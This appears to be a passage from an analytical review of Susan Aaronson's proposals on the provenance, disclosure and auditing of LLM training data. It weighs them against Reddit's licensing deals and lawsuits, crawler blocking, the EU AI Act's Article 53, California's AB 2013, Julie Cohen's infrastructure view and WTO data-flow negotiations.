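Reddit's managers decided in June 2023 to charge outside developers for access to its data. They wanted to be paid when others used Reddit's pages to build products such as chatbots. The charges also threatened independent apps that volunteer moderators relied on to run their forums, so on 12 June the moderators of thousands of forums began a protest, many by closing their forums to the public. Reddit kept the charges. Aaronson uses the episode to show that the company and its contributors had both realised that the posts were valuable, and she asks three questions about the result:

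1. Should LLM developers pay open-access sites for scraped data?
2. Should they pay the contributors and moderators too and, if so, how?
3. Should a few large companies control data that so many people helped to create?

She found no country that had addressed either of the questions about payment.

Reddit soon negotiated payment for its data. In early 2024, as it prepared to go public, it disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Google was one customer, and OpenAI signed its own agreement that May. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had kept scraping the site after saying it had stopped. In October 2025 it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms it accused of scraping Reddit posts from Google's results. Capstone's *Third-Party Web Scrapers Poised to Benefit from Growing AI Training Data Demand*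 reported that the parties in the Anthropic case were still disputing whether it belonged in state or federal court, with a hearing due in March 2026.

Reddit based its case against Anthropic on its user agreement and related claims, not on copyright. Its users own the copyright in their posts but give Reddit a broad licence to use them. Reddit can therefore sell access to writing it does not own, and its licensing contracts give the writers no share of the money. A small forum like the one in C4 lacks Reddit's size and legal department, so it has little chance of negotiating a similar deal.

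Requiring payment for scraped data could also worsen market concentration and favour the companies Aaronson worries about most, because a company that can afford to license Reddit's data has an advantage over a start-up that cannot. Aaronson treats payment and concentration as separate questions. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, argues that the largest technology firms gain power by combining data from several markets and stages of AI development, while competition authorities still tend to examine one product market at a time.

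### Blocking crawlers

Sites that cannot sell their data can try to keep crawlers out. Aaronson cites a 2023 count by the company Originality.AI, which found that 306 of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Only 85 blocked Google-Extended, Google's setting for AI training, and 28 blocked anthropic-ai. These differences suggest a weakness of robots.txt, since a site that wants to stop AI crawlers but still appear in search results usually has to know about each crawler and name it.

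Blocking spread quickly after that count. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that robots.txt files fully restricted about 5 percent of the tokens in C4. The share was at least 28 percent among the data set's most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions had appeared within a year.

A robots.txt file is still only a request in the United States, although Castro says that most major AI developers honour it and that EU copyright law requires them to respect machine-readable opt-outs. Some crawlers cause problems even for institutions that want to share. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, describes reports from late 2024 of bots overloading the servers of online cultural collections. Only a site's operator can edit its robots.txt file, so contributors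 cannot use it to keep their posts out of training data, or to share them if the site blocks all crawlers.

More blocking and licensing would also make it harder to build the representative data sets Aaronson wants. Castro argues that models trained only on licensed collections, such as news archives and academic journals, would have trouble with informal language, regional dialects and niche subjects. This is the best argument for permissive scraping, because the people who would disappear from the data are often those the web already covers poorly.

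Castro's economic argument is weaker. The report notes that US organisations produced 40 notable models in one year, Chinese organisations 15 and European ones 3, and suggests that access to data may be one reason. But China's rules on generative AI, as Aaronson describes them, require lawful sources and, in most cases, consent for personal data. These rules, strict on paper, evidently did not stop Chinese developers from building five times as many notable models as European developers did.

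### Whether contributors are leaving

Aaronson warned that people may hoard their data or stop contributing to open websites if companies keep taking their work without permission or reward. That would leave less information for everybody, including AI developers. She offered this as a possibility and had no data on participation.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar sites where ChatGPT was less accessible or less useful, including Russian and Chinese ones. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent, relative to those sites, within six months of ChatGPT's release. The decline fits Aaronson's prediction but probably has a different cause. Programmers could put their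 questions to a chatbot, so they had less need to ask in public, whether or not they objected to scraping.

After Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, several users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. The site suspended some of the accounts and restored the answers, which it could do because contributors publish there under a licence they cannot revoke.

The evidence from Wikipedia is less direct. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, partly, it said, because search engines and chatbots answer questions without sending people to the site. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers, since Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers. The drop in visits does not show that editors have left.

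## Her proposals for disclosure, audits and international rules, and what governments have done

Aaronson's remedies became more specific between 2023 and 2024. In the June 2023 *Barron's* article, which TRAILS republished, she asked Congress for three things:

- a national privacy law, with a body responsible for data protection;
- rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, on the data behind AI;
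- a review of web scraping, including whether firms that scrape should need a government licence and have to check that their data are consistent, complete and true.

In *Data Disquiet*, nine months later, Aaronson dropped the licensing idea and added:

- quarterly company reports on the data that firms acquire, collect, store and analyse, and how they use them;
- outside audits of data sets, including synthetic ones;
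- governance by objective instead of by type of data, in line with her systemic approach;
- a preference for open models such as BLOOM and OLMo.

Researchers from 60 countries built BLOOM on a French supercomputer, and the Allen Institute for AI published the training data for OLMo along with the model. Aaronson wants users, developers and policy makers to favour such models. But this would put little pressure on closed developers unless many customers cared more about documentation than performance.

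### What an auditor would receive and check

Under Aaronson's plan, a developer would tell an outside auditor where its data came from and how it tested the data for accuracy, validity and completeness while filtering and using them. The auditor would then verify that the information was complete.

For a data set like C4, the file would include the date of the crawl, the filtering rules and the results of any accuracy tests. An auditor could rerun the filters on a sample of pages to check the description. But C4's filters screened text for features such as punctuation and language, so the file's accuracy section might be almost empty. The developer could apparently still pass the audit by admitting this, because Aaronson's auditor checks the information about the data, not the data themselves.

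She is stricter about synthetic data, which she would have auditors check directly for accuracy, completeness and representativeness. She does not explain the difference or say what standard the auditors would apply. Accountants have detailed rules for judging a company's accounts, but nobody has agreed on comparable rules for judging whether trillions of tokens represent the world. An auditor who relied on the developer's own records could also miss a source the developer left out, such as a library of pirated books.

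### Corporate law and Anthropic's prospectus

Aaronson turned to corporate law because she considers a firm's handling of data "material to the health of the firm". In US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is good evidence that the source of training data can meet this test. The test protects investors, however. A data set that covers Nigeria poorly is a problem for Nigerian users, but it matters to shareholders only if it affects the company's business.

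Aaronson concedes that corporate governance rules do not cover government entities, privately held firms or public benefit companies. She is wrong about disclosure by public benefit companies. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and it still had to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC in October 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public for the first time, a duty that applies whatever the company's legal form. She is right about privately held firms, since Anthropic had no such duty while it was building its earlier models.

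Anthropic's prospectus treats training data partly as a legal risk. According to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, the company tells investors that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law and open-source licences apply to AI training, and defends its own practice as fair use. This helps investors judge the risk of lawsuits, but not the accuracy of the data. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the filing as a whole says little about the risks to people other than investors.

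The SEC also does not check the prospectus's contents the way Aaronson's proposed auditors would. The prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy.

In its *model training notice*, Anthropic lists freely available web pages, which its crawler ClaudeBot collects, among the sources of personal data for training. The forum member from the earlier example can learn from this how a post might reach the company, but not whether it did.

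### The documentation rules she started from

Aaronson cites an earlier proposal for documenting data sets. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set come with a document like the one that accompanies an electronic component. The data set's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses suit it.

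The National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* and accompanying guidance that developers keep similar records of where data originated, how they transformed and labelled the data, and what limits apply to its use. Aaronson points out that firms can ignore the framework because it is voluntary.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI bind providers of services to the public. They set requirements for lawful sources, consent and data quality, and they protect intellectual property. Aaronson credits China with doing more than any other country to connect data governance with AI governance.

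A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, turned part of this into a test. Providers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 percent must pass. Reviewers look for 31 listed risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. This is governance by objective, but the government chose objectives very different from Aaronson's. Any country that adopted her approach would have to decide who judges whether a data set is accurate, and that power is easy to abuse.

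### Whether any country required provenance in March 2024

Aaronson writes that "no nation has adopted mandates" requiring LLM developers to disclose the provenance of their data. This was too broad even when she wrote it, because Article 19 of the Chinese rules she had just described requires providers to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data when regulators ask. Her statement is true only of requirements to disclose this information to the public.

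The European Parliament approved such a disclosure duty on 13 March 2024, the month her paper came out. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including the LLMs behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must also keep a technical file on the type and provenance of the data, how they selected and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources, and give the file to regulators on request. Providers of some open models are exempt from keeping the file but must still publish the summary.

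*Data Disquiet* discusses the Act without mentioning Article 53. Aaronson writes that providers of "high-impact foundation models" must make their systems traceable and document how they built them, but she cites Articles 6 to 12, which cover high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot does not fall under those articles merely because its model is powerful.

The articles she cites are still relevant because Article 10 comes close to the standard she wants. Training data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". That last condition makes the standard workable for a hiring tool, whose developer can compare the data with the people likely to apply. A general chatbot has no single purpose, so it is much harder to define complete data for it. An amendment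 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Disclosure laws in Europe and the United States

The duties in Article 53 took effect on 2 August 2025, shortly after the European Commission published a template for the summary. Providers must name the large public data sets they used, describe licensed data, user data and synthetic data, and identify their crawlers. They must also list the top 10 percent of domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies only have to list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

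The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary is not always a breach. The low disclosure scores that Wan and colleagues reported are for models released before the duties applied, so they are a baseline for judging the law and do not show whether companies obey it.

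The only U.S. bill Aaronson discusses is the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which two members of Congress introduced in December 2023. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers must disclose about their training data. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

California went further with AB 2013, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. It must cover, among other things:

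- the sources or owners of the data sets;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them;
- when the data were collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law sets no penalty of its own, but xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a data set could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its own data sets or cleaning methods were distinctive enough to qualify. The ruling was preliminary, and a company that can describe a specific secret might do better.

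### A published summary, marked against her demands

In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model, with a summary for the EU. The table compares the EU template, the California law and the Apertus documents, including the technical report, with five things Aaronson asks for.

| Her demand | EU template | California AB 2013 | Apertus |
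|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Yes, but only the largest scraped domains | In general terms | Yes, with scripts for rebuilding the data |
| Changes to the data | Partly, mainly the removal of illegal content | Whether the developer made any, and why | Yes, with the filtering code |
| Rights to use the data | Licences and treatment of opt-outs | Whether data are copyrighted, bought or licensed | Partly |
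| Tests of accuracy | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | No | No | No, but outsiders can examine the data |

Apertus gets only a "partly" for rights because its developers relied largely on opt-outs. They looked up which websites blocked AI crawlers in early 2025 and also removed those sites' pages from older crawls. This went further than obeying robots.txt at the time of each crawl, and they estimate that it removed about 8 percent of the English tokens. But a site that has not blocked a crawler has not necessarily given permission, and its contributors may have had no say in the decision.

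The Apertus team used filters that favour pages resembling educational material, but a well-written page with a wrong date would probably pass them. The team also tested the finished model's factual knowledge. The results are useful to users but do not identify errors in the training data.

The two laws therefore cover much of the information Aaronson wanted about data sources, but almost none about data quality. The EU's confidential file partly makes up for this, because the Commission can request it and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. This is closer to a regulator's inspection than to the routine private audit she proposed.

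### Trade secrets, cost and vague summaries

Companies have good reason to protect how they select and mix data, since rivals could copy a successful approach. The EU template addresses this by requiring less detail about licensed data than about public data sets. A developer can also disclose where data came from without publishing the data.

Cost is a stronger objection to Aaronson's plan than to the laws governments have passed. Quarterly reports and outside audits would be a small expense for Google but a large one for a start-up, which could increase the concentration she worries about. The EU reduces the burden on smaller companies, but they disclose less information as a result. It also lets providers of older models omit information that would be disproportionately hard to recover, if they disclose and explain the gaps.

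Whether a summary is too vague depends on what the reader wants from it. If a large company had scraped a collection the size of C4, which has 15.7 million domains, it would have to list the top 10 percent, or about 1.57 million. That list would include the Zettelkasten forum, which supplied about 190,000 tokens. C4 contains only about 156 billion tokens, so at most 821,000 domains could have supplied that many. A small company that had scraped the same pages could stop at 1,000 domains and would almost certainly leave the forum out.

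A list of domains would give the forum's owner a reason to complain or ask for payment. But a member could not use it to find out whether a particular post survived the filters, and a researcher would learn very little from it about how accurate the posts were. California's summaries can be even vaguer, since the law does not require a list of domains.

### Cohen's alternative: data sets as infrastructure

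In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, agrees with Aaronson that governments have focused on models and neglected data, but she doubts that disclosure is enough. She treats very large data sets as infrastructure. Like roads or power grids, they support many other activities and influence how people do them, usually without anyone noticing until something breaks.

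Cohen traces false and antisocial chatbot output partly to the platforms where much of their training text originated. These platforms collect data on users' behaviour and encourage content that holds their attention. Even a perfect record of where this text came from would not stop a model from learning from it.

She therefore wants to keep three kinds of data out of training sets altogether: behavioural data about what people engage with, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake activity. She also wants regulators to supervise synthetic data, and governments to use grants and purchasing to encourage smaller, carefully chosen data sets.

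Cohen challenges Aaronson's audit plan, calling it "foolhardy" to rely on companies or third-party auditors for adequate disclosure. She cites the history of financial regulation, including the failures of Enron's auditors and of credit rating agencies. In both cases, the companies being examined paid their examiners. Aaronson says developers should hire their auditors, which could create the same conflict of interest. Aaronson's plan would be stronger if a regulator chose the auditors or repeated some of their checks.

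Cohen's plan is harder to carry out than Aaronson's. Developers can record where a page came from far more easily than they can tell whether someone was paid to write it. The plan's boundaries are also unclear. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", a score based on votes. A ban on engagement data might cover this practice, although OpenAI used the votes to find pages that people considered worthwhile. Cohen presents her proposals as options to explore and sets aside whether US free speech law would allow them.

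She also explains why the older model of public utility regulation does not solve the problem. It is good at making a company provide fair access to electricity or water, but much weaker at controlling where the supply comes from. Opening a large data set to every start-up would help competition but spread the same flaws to more models.

### Scraping across borders

Aaronson argues that national rules cannot fully govern scraped data, because a scraper takes material from many countries at once. A company in California may train a model on a post that a person in Kenya wrote for a site hosted in Germany. In *Data Disquiet* she complains that policy makers have not settled internationally whether scraping is legal. Her training in trade policy led her to consider the World Trade Organization (WTO). She doubts it is the best place for the subject, but describes it as the only international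 body with a rules-based system that addresses data.

Rules on cross-border data flows would establish when a government may stop data from leaving the country, for instance to protect privacy, but Aaronson acknowledges that they would not decide whether scraping is legal. She thinks developing countries could use the negotiations to gain more influence over how others use their data, but many of them would prefer to keep the data under their own control.

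Aaronson (2024), in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, followed these talks to November 2024. About 90 WTO members had been negotiating rules on electronic commerce, and in July 2024 they produced a "stabilized text". It covers personal data but does not mention AI or include a binding rule on the free flow of data. The United States had promoted such rules since 1997, but in late 2023 it withdrew its support for provisions on data flows, encryption and source code to gain more freedom to regulate its own technology companies.

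That essay also repeats her mistake about the EU. She writes that the Union "will soon finalize" rules requiring high-risk systems to disclose more about provenance, but the AI Act had entered into force three months earlier. She also leaves out the summaries for general-purpose models again.

Adding the WTO text to the organisation's rules requires consensus, and India and a few other members have objected. Sixty-six members announced a plan in March 2026 to apply it among themselves in the meantime. The text does not address AI, so Aaronson's complaint that trade negotiators have ignored scraping still applies.

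Her remedies also conflict, because she wants privacy laws that protect people from scrapers but warns that barriers to data flows make representative data sets harder to build. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) gives the EU's privacy law as an example of such a barrier. It lets personal data flow freely only to places whose protection the EU considers adequate, and she counted 15 of them in 2024. She accepts that the law is meant to protect privacy but argues that such rules can still distort trade. Trade agreements have exceptions for this kind of conflict, but they leave governments to argue case by case over when a privacy rule becomes protectionism.

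The EU, meanwhile, regulates foreign developers without a treaty. Article 53 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. The training data summary must be public, so the Kenyan writer can read it even though Kenya had no part in writing the law.
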